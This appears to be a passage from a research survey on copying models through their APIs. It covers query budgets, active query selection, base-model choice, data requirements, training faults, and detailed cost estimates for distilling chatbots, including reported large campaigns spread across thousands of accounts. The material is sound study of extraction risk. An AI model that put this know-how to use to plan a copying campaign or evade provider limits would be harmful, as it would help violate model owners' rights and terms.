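The numbers in the third column don't all count the same thing. According to the *Stanford Alpaca* documentation, text-davinci-003 wrote 20 instructions at a time, so the 52,000 examples took fewer than 52,000 requests. For s1, the researchers sent Gemini about 59,000 questions and discarded most of the answers to arrive at 1,000 examples.

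How much extra queries help depends on the task. Krishna and colleagues' copy was 91.4% accurate on film reviews. Using a tenth as many queries lowered that to 89.6%, and using ten times as many didn't raise it. The sentence-comparison copy was 68.0% accurate with a tenth of the queries, 77.8% with the full number and 79.3% with ten times as many. Yes-or-no questions about a passage were much harder. After 9,427 queries the copy was right 66.8% of the time, when always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. With fifty times as many queries it reached 72.7%, still short of the target's 76.1%. The same increase raised its fidelity from 72.5% to 84.7%, about twice the gain in accuracy.

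### When more queries don't make a better copy

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the query budget directly. They copied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with openly available weights that Meta released in 2024, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, as the base. They ran each of four methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, training a new copy each time. For two of the methods, about 80% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from public sets of questions.

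The four methods collect and use answers differently:

- SeqKD trains on the target's full replies with the next-token loss.
- SODA starts from the SeqKD copy and adds the preference training described above.
- Model Leeching puts the prompts into fixed templates, extracts the bare answer from each reply and trains only on that.
- QEDKS begins with a few seed questions, expands them with templates and asks follow-up questions about the target's answers. With a budget of 1,000, it turned three seeds into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups.

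The researchers measured fidelity on 3,000 open-ended prompts with BERTScore, which compares the wording of two replies and gives credit for words with similar meanings. Identical replies score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
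| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Using a hundred times as many queries improved accuracy for only one method, and by less than a point. Model Leeching's accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Fidelity fell sharply for every method except QEDKS.

Fidelity fell for different reasons. The SeqKD and SODA copies began to repeat themselves. With SeqKD, the share of four-word sequences that were repeats rose from 12% at 100 queries to 46% at 10,000. The Model Leeching copy became less repetitive, but its replies no longer resembled the target's because it had trained on bare answers.

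Extra data may still help a copier despite these results. The base model could already follow instructions and came from the same family as the target. SeqKD updates the weights once for every 32 examples, so 100 examples allow four updates at most. The copy trained on 100 examples must be almost identical to the base model, and its score of 60.7% is probably close to the base model's own. The benchmark's results tables don't list the base model's score, so it's hard to tell how much any of the copies learned from the target.

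The researchers also kept each method's training settings the same at every query budget. Some of the damage at 10,000 queries may therefore come from settings that suited smaller datasets, and a copier who noticed the repetition could stop earlier or train more gently. Even so, a copier who collects more answers and reruns the same script can end up with a worse copy.

The choice of base model can even reverse the ranking of methods. Liu and colleagues tested defences on a different pair of models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, as the base. With 1,000 queries and no defence, the copy made with QEDKS reached 63.3% accuracy and the one made with SeqKD reached 57.6%. With the Llama models, SeqKD had been 2 points ahead.

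The number of queries, here a thousand, is therefore a poor guide to how good a copy will be. At that budget with the Llama models, Model Leeching produced copies that answered almost as accurately as those from any other method, but their replies read the least like the target's.

### Choosing each query from the last answers

A copier can try to save queries by choosing new ones based on the answers so far, which researchers call active learning. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016 for their models with several categories.

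Orekondy and colleagues developed a version for image classifiers. They sorted a large pool of pictures into a tree of categories, from broad to narrow. Their program picks a branch, sends pictures from it to the target and calculates a reward from the answers. The reward can be higher when the target is confident, when its answers are varied, or when the current copy's answers differ from the target's. The program then picks branches with high rewards more often. When the target is a bird classifier, the program gradually ends up sending mostly pictures of birds and other animals.

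Active selection needed far fewer queries than random selection when the pool included the target's training pictures. The pool held 2.2 million pictures, and the bird classifier had trained on about 6,000 of them. To produce a copy with 68.3% accuracy, random selection took 60,000 queries and active selection took 10,000. A real copier usually doesn't have the target's training pictures. With a general collection of photographs, the improvement was mostly slight, and in one of the better cases active selection reached a given accuracy about 1.5 times as fast as random selection.

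Active selection can do worse than random selection. One of the targets, which graded eye disease from medical photographs, gave high-confidence answers for every picture it received, including everyday snapshots, so its confidence didn't help the program choose pictures. With pictures from ImageNet, active selection produced a copy with 44.6% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for random selection.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method as a standard attack. Other researchers have tried to avoid needing real pictures by training a second network to generate useful ones. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), this takes millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets takes thousands. Using a public photo collection seems to save a great many queries, even when its subjects don't match the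 target model's.

Active selection is harder with text. Krishna and colleagues tried to adapt methods that adjust an input until the target nearly changes its answer, but had little success because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. They also trained five versions of the target that differed only in their random starting points, and gave all five the same nonsense questions. Questions on which the five agreed made much better training data than questions picked at random, especially in small sets. A copier doesn't have five versions of the target, so the researchers suggested measuring agreement among several copies instead, but left that for later work.

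*Greybox Extraction of Natural Language Models* saves queries in another way, by combining training with the kind of algebra that recovers simple models exactly. Its method needed fewer queries than Krishna and colleagues' and was up to 3% more accurate with large query budgets. It also worked with few queries if they resembled the text the target normally received.

The evidence on chatbots is more limited. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes QEDKS, a recent method that picks queries by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. But Liu and colleagues ran QEDKS with the perplexity-based schedule turned off, so their results can't show whether this kind of selection reduces the number of queries needed.

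Filtering the questions in s1 mostly reduced training, because the researchers had already sent all 59,029 to Gemini. They could have cut the number of queries by about half if they had removed the easy questions first. They identified these by giving the questions to two free models and comparing the answers with known solutions, which didn't require Gemini. They could not have selected for long reasoning traces in advance, because they needed Gemini's replies to measure the traces.

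### Why a thousand examples can be enough

The base model for s1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already good at mathematics. It solved 84% of a standard set of 500 competition problems and 8 of the 30 harder problems in the table. Training on 1,000 examples raised these results to 92.6% and 15 of 30. The researchers then inserted the word "Wait" whenever the copy was about to stop reasoning, so that it would continue and perhaps correct a mistake. This technique, which needed nothing from the target, raised the score on the harder problems to 17 of 30, one fewer than Gemini.

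A thousand worked solutions can't teach a model mathematics from nothing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the result that the ability to reason was already latent in the base model's weights. On this view, the examples mainly taught the copy to work through a problem at length before answering. That would explain why the copy could learn from solutions that were often wrong, and why training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000.

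The choice of examples still mattered. When the researchers chose 1,000 at random, only by length, or only by variety, the copy did about 30% worse on average on the harder problems. A small set apparently has to consist of problems that are difficult for the base model and cover many subjects.

Krishna and colleagues tested the importance of the base model more directly by training a small network called QANet to copy their question-answering model. QANet started with ready-made representations of individual words but no broader training in language. It was able to learn the task, scoring 79.5 on the 100-point overlap measure when trained on real questions with the target's answers. When trained on made-up questions about Wikipedia passages, it scored only 58.9, while a copy that started from BERT scored 86.1 with the same kind of questions. A copy therefore needed good prompts unless its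 base model had already been trained broadly on language.

The strength of the base model also mattered more than whether it matched the target's. The target was built on BERT, but a copy that started from XLNet, a stronger language model, scored 89.2, close to the target's 90.6. A copy that started from a smaller version of BERT scored 81.2. The copier can partly make up for a limited number of queries by choosing a better base model, and free ones have improved a lot since 2019.

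Larger datasets may still produce better copies. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size as s1 on 800,000 examples from its R1 model, and the fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the harder competition problems, compared with 56.7% for s1. The number of examples can't explain the whole gap, because R1 was also a better teacher than s1's teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scoring 79.8% against 60.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could achieve the same result.

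A small set of examples is least likely to be enough when the base model lacks the knowledge the copier wants. Alpaca wrote fluent answers in the style of text-davinci-003, but it answered that the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. Fine-tuning on a few examples can teach a model how to answer a whole class of questions, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the examples nor the base model.

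## What the copier must already know

The copier must know what inputs the target model normally handles, what kind of model it is, and how to train, debug and evaluate a copy. The researchers in these experiments usually knew more about their targets than an outsider would.

A copier can buy, download or look up much of this. Public collections supply photographs, text and exam questions, but not the scans held by a particular hospital. A provider's documentation explains what a product is for. Base models, training programs and benchmark tests are free to download. Experience in diagnosing failed training runs is harder to get, so a copier without it has to hire someone who has it or learn from their own failed runs.

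### Data like the target's

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested how much it helps a copier to have data like the target's. Their main target sorted the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a public dataset, into ten categories such as "dog" and "truck", with 95.54% accuracy. They gave the copier a random share of the target's training pictures, without the labels. The copier sent these pictures to the target and trained on the probabilities it returned. With 10% of the pictures, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%. The researchers also copied a language model that judged with 83.64% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. Copies made with the same shares of that model's training data reached 77.85% and 81.94% accuracy.

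The copier then added unrelated pictures to its own until the number of queries equalled the size of the target's training set. This helped a lot when the copier had few of the training pictures. With only 1% of them, plus photographs of house numbers, the copy correctly classified 75.33% of pictures of dogs, trucks and other things. A copier with half of the training pictures gained at most 1.4% from the extra ones.

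Copying without any real pictures took far more queries. DFME, an attack that generates its own inputs, worked well with a budget of 20 million queries, over 300 times the number of pictures in CIFAR-10.

Shafran and colleagues argue that unrelated inputs help only because targets happen to give informative answers to them. They tested this by making the target give its real answer when it was confident and a consistent but false one when it wasn't. Copiers who relied on unrelated pictures then did about as badly as those who used only their few genuine pictures, and sometimes worse. The effect was weaker for text, probably because unrelated sentences still share many words with the target's training text.

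The experiment shows where the copier's information came from, but ordinary services don't answer this way, and doing so would make them less accurate. The mildest of the four settings lowered the target's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.4%, and the strictest lowered it to 2.3%. The paper also estimates that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the target's own data, judging by whether the target answers with high confidence. But that estimate holds only after the researchers made the target less confident. With the usual setting, 59% of random inputs passed the same test.

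A copier can work without data like the target's training data, but then needs more queries. Easy tasks require less of this data. For models that read house numbers or sorted film reviews, 5% of the training data was enough to make a good copy.

### A stolen model or cheap labels?

Shafran and colleagues also tested what a copier with suitable data gains from the target. They trained three copies on the same pictures, one with the target's full probabilities, one with only the target's labels, and one with the dataset's correct labels. The three were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. The researchers concluded that the target mostly served as a labelling service. Full probabilities clearly helped only copiers who had very little suitable data and used very different inputs to make up for it.

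If the target only supplies labels, the copier could pay people for them instead. Let $n$ be the number of inputs that the owner had to label, $p$ the price of each label and $c$ the cost of finding each input, and let $n_a$, $p_a$ and $c_a$ be the same quantities for the copier. Copying is cheaper than building the dataset from scratch if

$$n_a(p_a + c_a) < n(p + c).$$

The researchers estimated that labelling CIFAR-10 through Amazon would cost $2,400, or 4 cents a picture, treating the pictures as free. DFME's 20 million queries would cost less than that only if each were under 0.012 cents, barely more than Amazon charged per prediction in 2016. A copier who needs only 3,000 queries could pay up to 80 cents each before spending $2,400, but people would label the same 3,000 pictures for $120, so querying the model is cheaper than hiring them only below 4 cents a query.

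For someone who wants an accurate classifier, copying is mainly a way to save on labelling, and may not save much. The spammer who wants a private stand-in for a filter, however, needs the filter's own answers, including its mistakes, which no labelling service sells. Shafran and colleagues tested only accuracy.

Labels can also be expensive. The researchers give medical data as an example. Chatbot answers are another, because a "label" may be a long proof or a working program that would take an expert hours to write. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as a way of making synthetic data. Another commentary, *why do some chinese ai labs distill*, suggests that if laboratories lost access to the models they distil, some would suffer a temporary setback, but a data industry would then grow to meet the demand.

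Copying a chatbot's skill can also save a lot on training data. The copier may not even need that particular chatbot. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) are now strong enough to serve as teachers, and may be easier to distil from.

### What published attacks take for granted

Academic papers on copying often give the copier advantages that a real one wouldn't have. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* examines 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorts them by what the copier knows. The copier may have the target's own kind of data, other data on the same subject, unrelated data or none. The copy may or may not share the target's design. The target may return labels, probabilities, or explanations of its decisions. This makes 24 combinations. A quarter of them had no papers,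 and no combination had more than 11. Results from different combinations aren't really comparable, and few of the papers stated their assumptions explicitly.

Several common choices make copying look easier than it is:

- Some papers split one dataset between the target and the copier. Real copiers would rarely have such a close match.
- Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the copy started from an already trained model. In the other 29, readers can't tell how much of the copy's ability came from the target.
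- All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of tiny grey pictures, of digits and of clothing. One attack that sent random noise copied a digit classifier but failed on CIFAR-10.
- Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. In a survey of deployed models that the review cites, outsiders most often couldn't query the model at all, and some owners allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. (Unlimited access was the second most common answer.)

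In most papers, the goal is to copy everything the target model does, but a real copier might want only part of it. One review cites an experiment in which copying only some of a classifier's categories gave better results for the same number of queries.

Knowing the target's design seems to matter less than the algebraic attacks on small networks might suggest. Shafran and colleagues copied three sizes of CIFAR-10 classifier and found almost no difference in difficulty when the goal was accuracy. The review does find that a copy with the same design as the target is better for finding inputs that fool both models. Zhao and colleagues argue that the technical barriers to copying language models fall as commercial models settle on the same basic design, the transformer. A copier who trains an imitation can download a transformer without knowing how many layers the target has.

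Matching the copy to its teacher still takes some judgement. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), small models can struggle to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones, and choosing the right teacher remains an open problem.

### Running the training and finding faults

Someone who wants to train a language model on another model's reasoning can download nearly everything they need. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tested a defence using free Qwen base models, two public sets of reasoning traces, the free training program Llama-Factory and public benchmarks. But some of the base models could handle only 4,000 tokens at a time, a limit that a beginner might not have noticed. Many reasoning traces are longer than that, so the researchers had to change a setting inside those models.

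Training recipes are also public. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives one for reasoning models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, the team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to choose it, and the resulting dataset has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. A copier interested in those subjects can skip the experiments. Some general advice is available for other subjects. *NaturalThoughts* (2025), for example, found that selecting traces for difficulty and variety of reasoning worked better than selecting them at random.

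The copier also has to know when reasoning traces are worth using. They are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so training on them takes more compute. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by having one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. For the same amount of compute, traces were better only on open-ended tasks and for copies with at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, a mixture of 25% to 50% traces gave most of the benefit.

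When training goes wrong, the symptoms don't always point to the cause. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes training small models on a larger model's reasoning about how to summarise court opinions. When asked for a summary, the small models often produced more reasoning instead. The fix, which was easy to make but harder to think of, was to keep the ordinary request for a summary in the training prompts.

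*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes copies that reached a correct answer, started to check it and then switched to a wrong one. When the researchers had the teacher continue from the same point, it stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time, so they attributed the switch to instability picked up in training rather than to missing knowledge. Someone had to think of that comparison and run it to find the cause. AI agents can now do some of this work, but the copier still has to recognise when they get it wrong.

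### How style misled the judges in 2023

A copier who can't judge the result may stop too early or pay for data that makes the copy worse. In early 2023, several groups reported that they had nearly matched ChatGPT by training small models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by making their own copies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They built their main dataset from ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online, so they didn't have to query ChatGPT for it.

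About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends.

Imitation did not, however, raise scores on tests with correct answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. The larger LLaMA scored 20 before it was trained on the conversations and 15 afterward. The copies also did not improve on a general-knowledge exam or a programming test, and more data didn't help.

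The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the copy with the most training 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One copy explained a machine-learning algorithm in much the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got everything wrong. Workers without expert knowledge had little chance of noticing such errors.

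Copying a single task went better. Gudibande and colleagues took ten questions with answers from Natural Questions, had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more in the same style, and trained on those alone. The larger LLaMA's score rose from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. Starting from a larger base model also helped much more than adding conversations did. The researchers concluded that imitation couldn't close a large gap in ability without a far better base model or an enormous amount of data, and that companies with much stronger models were fairly safe from it.

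### What better base models and reasoning traces have changed

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) correctly argued that a copy's ability depends heavily on its base model. Freely available base models have since become much stronger, which is why s1 could do so well at mathematics after training on a thousand examples. The paper's pessimism about imitation itself now looks less justified, because its copies were trained on ordinary chat answers rather than long reasoning traces.

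In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 44.2% of a set of competition problems after training on full traces, but only 10.4% after training on final answers alone. On school mathematics, the scores were 74.9% and 6.1%. Some of this gap is probably because training on bare answers teaches a model to answer without working anything out. Traces from open models can also work well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a million such examples, matched DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size on competition mathematics and programming.

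However, these gains can be as narrow as the 2023 study would suggest. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen3 model, keeping only those with correct answers. They compared the copy on three groups of tasks with a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions, which received a reward for each correct answer but no solutions to imitate.

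| Average score | Base model | Trained on the teacher's traces | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

On other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and planning, the copy's average score rose from 30.2 to 45.3, but its programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. A copier who tested only mathematics would have judged the project a success and missed the drop in programming. Mixing other kinds of examples into the training might have prevented some of that drop.

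A copier who has reference answers may not need the target at all. In the same comparison, Huan and colleagues used such answers to get a better model without any imitation. This may not hold for smaller models. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), citing DeepSeek's work, says that training them on a large model's reasoning is more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

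Facts are still harder to copy than skills. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used a method in which the copy writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught by a mathematics specialist improved from 17.41% to 23.88% on competition problems. When the teacher was instead a specialist that knew 84.55% of a set of recent facts, the model's score on those facts fell from 11.25% to 9.64%.

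The cause was largely the loss function. The usual one for this method weights each disagreement by the copy's own probabilities, so a fact that is new to the copy gets almost no weight. When Tang and Yang weighted by the teacher's probabilities instead, recall of made-up facts in a controlled test rose from 10.95% to 54.10%. Both versions need token probabilities that commercial chatbots mostly don't return, so the evidence about copying through an API is indirect. But plain training on the target's text is closer to the teacher-weighted version. That fits the 2023 result, where the copies learned facts from 6,000 factual questions and not from general conversation.

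Newer results have overturned the "false promise" conclusion for skills such as mathematics, where the base model already has the necessary knowledge and the copier can obtain good worked solutions. They haven't overturned it for broad factual knowledge or all-round ability. Because the leading chatbots don't show their raw reasoning, the most impressive results come from teacher models that the copier could have downloaded instead.

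### The skills for two jobs

The first job is to copy one narrow classifier, such as a spam filter, when the copier can send it thousands of inputs.

| Skill | Basis |
|---|---|
| Finding inputs like the target's, or a large public collection to use instead | Evidence: Shafran and colleagues; Orekondy and colleagues |
| Writing a script that sends the inputs and saves the answers | Judgement: routine programming |
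| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | Evidence that this works: Krishna and colleagues. Judgement that a beginner could manage it from a tutorial |
| Testing the copy against the target on fresh inputs | Evidence: Orekondy and colleagues had to build such a test for a commercial service |

The second job is to copy a broad skill, such as programming, from a leading chatbot.

| Skill | Basis |
|---|---|
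| Choosing varied and difficult prompts | Evidence: Muennighoff and colleagues; *NaturalThoughts* |
| Choosing a base model that already has most of the knowledge | Evidence: Gudibande and colleagues; Krishna and colleagues |
| Getting good training material from a target that hides its reasoning | Evidence that traces matter, mostly from mathematics. Judgement that doing without them takes considerable skill |
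| Running large training jobs and tracing faults to their causes | Judgement, based on the failures that researchers report |
| Testing for damage outside the copied skill | Evidence: Huan and colleagues |
| Telling a correct answer from a convincing one, with an expert's help if necessary | Evidence: Gudibande and colleagues |

A programmer who has trained a few models could probably do the first job alone. The second seems to require experience fine-tuning language models and expert knowledge of the subject being copied. Both estimates are judgements, since none of these studies tested whether novices could do the work.

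## Compute, money and time

Someone copying a model pays for the target's answers and for the processor time to train on them, and has to wait for the answers to arrive. For a language model, three formulas give first estimates of the two costs and the wait.

### The formulas

Most providers charge per token, with one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for those the model writes. For $N$ queries,

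$$\text{query cost} = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}).$$

Here $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the average token counts of a prompt and an answer, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Hidden reasoning is billed as output, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes for Anthropic's models. If a model writes 1,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 500-token answer, the copier pays for 2,000 output tokens but can train on only 500, so each usable token costs four times the list price.

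For training, the usual rule of thumb is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters the copy uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens, counted again every time the training passes over them. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token.) Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Dividing the total by the number of operations a GPU, or graphics processor, performs per second gives the training time.

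The time needed to collect the answers is

$$\text{days} = \frac{N}{qA},$$

where $q$ is the number of queries each account sends per day and $A$ is the number of accounts.

### A budget for 100,000 answers

Suppose a copier sends 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and gets a 2,000-token answer to each one. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists several older models at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, each exchange costs 5.25 cents and the whole set costs $5,250. The table repeats the calculation for other models. Its prices for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

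| Target | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $1,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $4,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $8,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $10,500 |

Anthropic charges half price to customers who submit requests in a batch and wait for the answers, which would reduce the Opus 5.5 bill to $2,100. A more ambitious copier would need more prompts. Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts, and a million exchanges of this size with Opus 5.5 would cost $42,000.

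The 100,000 exchanges contain 250 million tokens. Three passes over them with an 8-billion-parameter base model take

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (7.5 \times 10^8) = 3.6 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision, would need 25 hours. In practice, the copier would probably spread the job over several GPUs, because adjusting every parameter of a model this size takes more memory than one H100 has. Eight GPUs would finish in a little over three hours and use about the same number of GPU-hours.

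*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a median rent of about $3.39 per hour for an H100, with prices from about $2 to $12. At these prices, the training run would cost about $85 at the median and $300 at the top of the range. The answers from Opus 5.5 cost about 50 times as much as training on them once.

That ratio is the same for any number of queries, because both costs grow in proportion to that number. It does change with the size of the copy, and by the same formula, training would cost as much as the queries at around 400 billion active parameters. GPU rents matter much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents, which would add only $34 to an $85 training run.

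Collecting the answers could take longer than training on them. If each answer takes 20 seconds and the copier runs ten requests at a time, 100,000 answers take a little over two days. The provider's limits determine whether an account can sustain that rate. Anthropic's limits are higher for customers in higher usage tiers. At 860 queries a day, one account would need 116 days to collect the same number of answers.

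### A budget for 151 million exchanges

The figure of 860 comes from the largest copying campaign any provider has described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. If Anthropic's figures are right, the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account.

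At the peak rate, 151 million exchanges would take about 50 days. They were spread over as many as 92 days, so the average rate was probably a little over half the peak. One account sending 860 queries a day would need about 480 years to send that many. Large business customers can negotiate higher limits, so a copier who wants this many answers within a few months needs either a very large number of accounts or a provider willing to serve one customer at that volume.

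The number of queries per account also varies widely. Lawfare reports an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, sent from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, if all the accounts were active throughout. At that rate, sending 3 million a day would take about 117,000 accounts.

The campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7. CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, says that every Opus model released in 2026 before Opus 5.5 cost $5 and $25 per million tokens. With the same 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers as before, the exchanges would have cost $7.9 million at list price. Anthropic doesn't give their real length, which makes a large difference:

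| Tokens per answer | Cost per exchange | Cost of 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 cents | $2.3 million |
| 2,000 | 5.25 cents | $7.9 million |
| 10,000 | 25.25 cents | $38.1 million |
| 25,000 | 62.75 cents | $94.8 million |

The longer answers are plausible. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when estimating the size of earlier campaigns against Claude.

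Long prompts raise the cost too. When a model works on a program over many steps, each request usually repeats most of what came before. If each exchange has 20,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, it costs 12.5 cents, and the whole campaign costs $18.9 million. But on these older models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text its system has kept from an earlier request. If 18,000 of the 20,000 input tokens qualify, the total falls to about $6.6 million, plus a charge for storing the text.

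Copiers may have paid much less than list price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who offer Claude tokens in China for as little as 10% of the usual price. At that rate, the $7.9 million would fall to about $790,000. According to Anthropic, the services that provide such access also use stolen payment cards and API keys, so other people sometimes pay for the tokens.

These discounts may explain some very low estimates. The website Boxmining guessed that the three laboratories in Anthropic's February report had spent "maybe tens of thousands of dollars" on API fees. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, their 16 million exchanges would cost $840,000 with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. For the total to stay below $100,000, the answers would have to average fewer than 150 tokens, or the laboratories would need a discount of around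 90%.

Training on all 151 million exchanges would still be cheap by comparison. Three passes with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 38,000 GPU-hours, or $128,000 at the median rent. A thousand GPUs could do it in a day and a half. The same training would cost $1.6 million for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

A copier may need far less data than this. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an openly published language model, had 20 billion tokens. Buying that many output tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost $400,000.

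### Costs beyond the queries

The $4,200 for the smaller project buys 100,000 answers, but a copier also needs good prompts. Lambert says that finding them is now often the hardest part, especially when each prompt needs a carefully designed environment in which the model can later be trained. For a coding task, that environment might include a working copy of a program and tests that show whether the model has fixed it.

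Cleaning the answers can take more queries than collecting them. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June 2026 to the Chinese developer Zhipu, and says most of them were for cleaning up outputs Zhipu had already collected. The $N$ in the cost formula should therefore include every query for cleaning, grading and testing.

Failed training runs can push the cost of training above the cost of the queries, because a copier buys the answers once but may train on them many times. After 50 runs, the copier in the smaller project would have spent as much on GPUs as on Opus 5.5. A thousand runs, roughly as many as Guha and colleagues needed to develop their training recipe, would cost about $85,000. Liu and colleagues found that money spent on extra queries can also be wasted.

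The next table adds some of these costs to the smaller project. It includes four weeks of an engineer's work and ten minutes of an expert's time to check each of 500 answers, both at $100 an hour. These wages and hours are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from Opus 5.5 | 100,000 | $4,200 |
| Training | 20 runs, 500 GPU-hours | $1,700 |
| Engineer | 160 hours | $16,000 |
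| Expert checking | 83 hours | $8,300 |
| **Total for a finished copy** | | **$30,200** |
| Running the copy for a year | One H100, rented continuously | $29,700 |

On these assumptions, the answers account for only 14% of the cost of the finished copy, and wages for 80%. A copier who already has the skills and works unpaid could do the project for about $6,000.

Reinforcement learning would add more, because the copy has to write its own answers during training. Most of the compute goes into writing them, and answers from another model can't replace them, as *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter copy attempts 20,000 problems 16 times each, writing 8,000 tokens per attempt. Training on all these attempts would take about 85 GPU-hours. Writing them requires a third as many operations, but GPUs perform these much less efficiently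 because the model produces one token at a time. At a tenth as many operations per second as in training, writing the attempts would take 284 GPU-hours. Writing and training together would cost about $1,250.

Using a leading chatbot to grade the attempts would cost far more. Fable 5.2 would cost about $27,000 to read all 320,000 attempts and write a 500-token verdict on each. Lambert argues that copiers can't afford to use Fable this way and wouldn't gain much from it, because such grading is unreliable. Lambert also describes fine-tuning on a chatbot's answers as only the start of a long process. To get close to strong open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a developer would have to generate and filter more data and then do extensive reinforcement learning.

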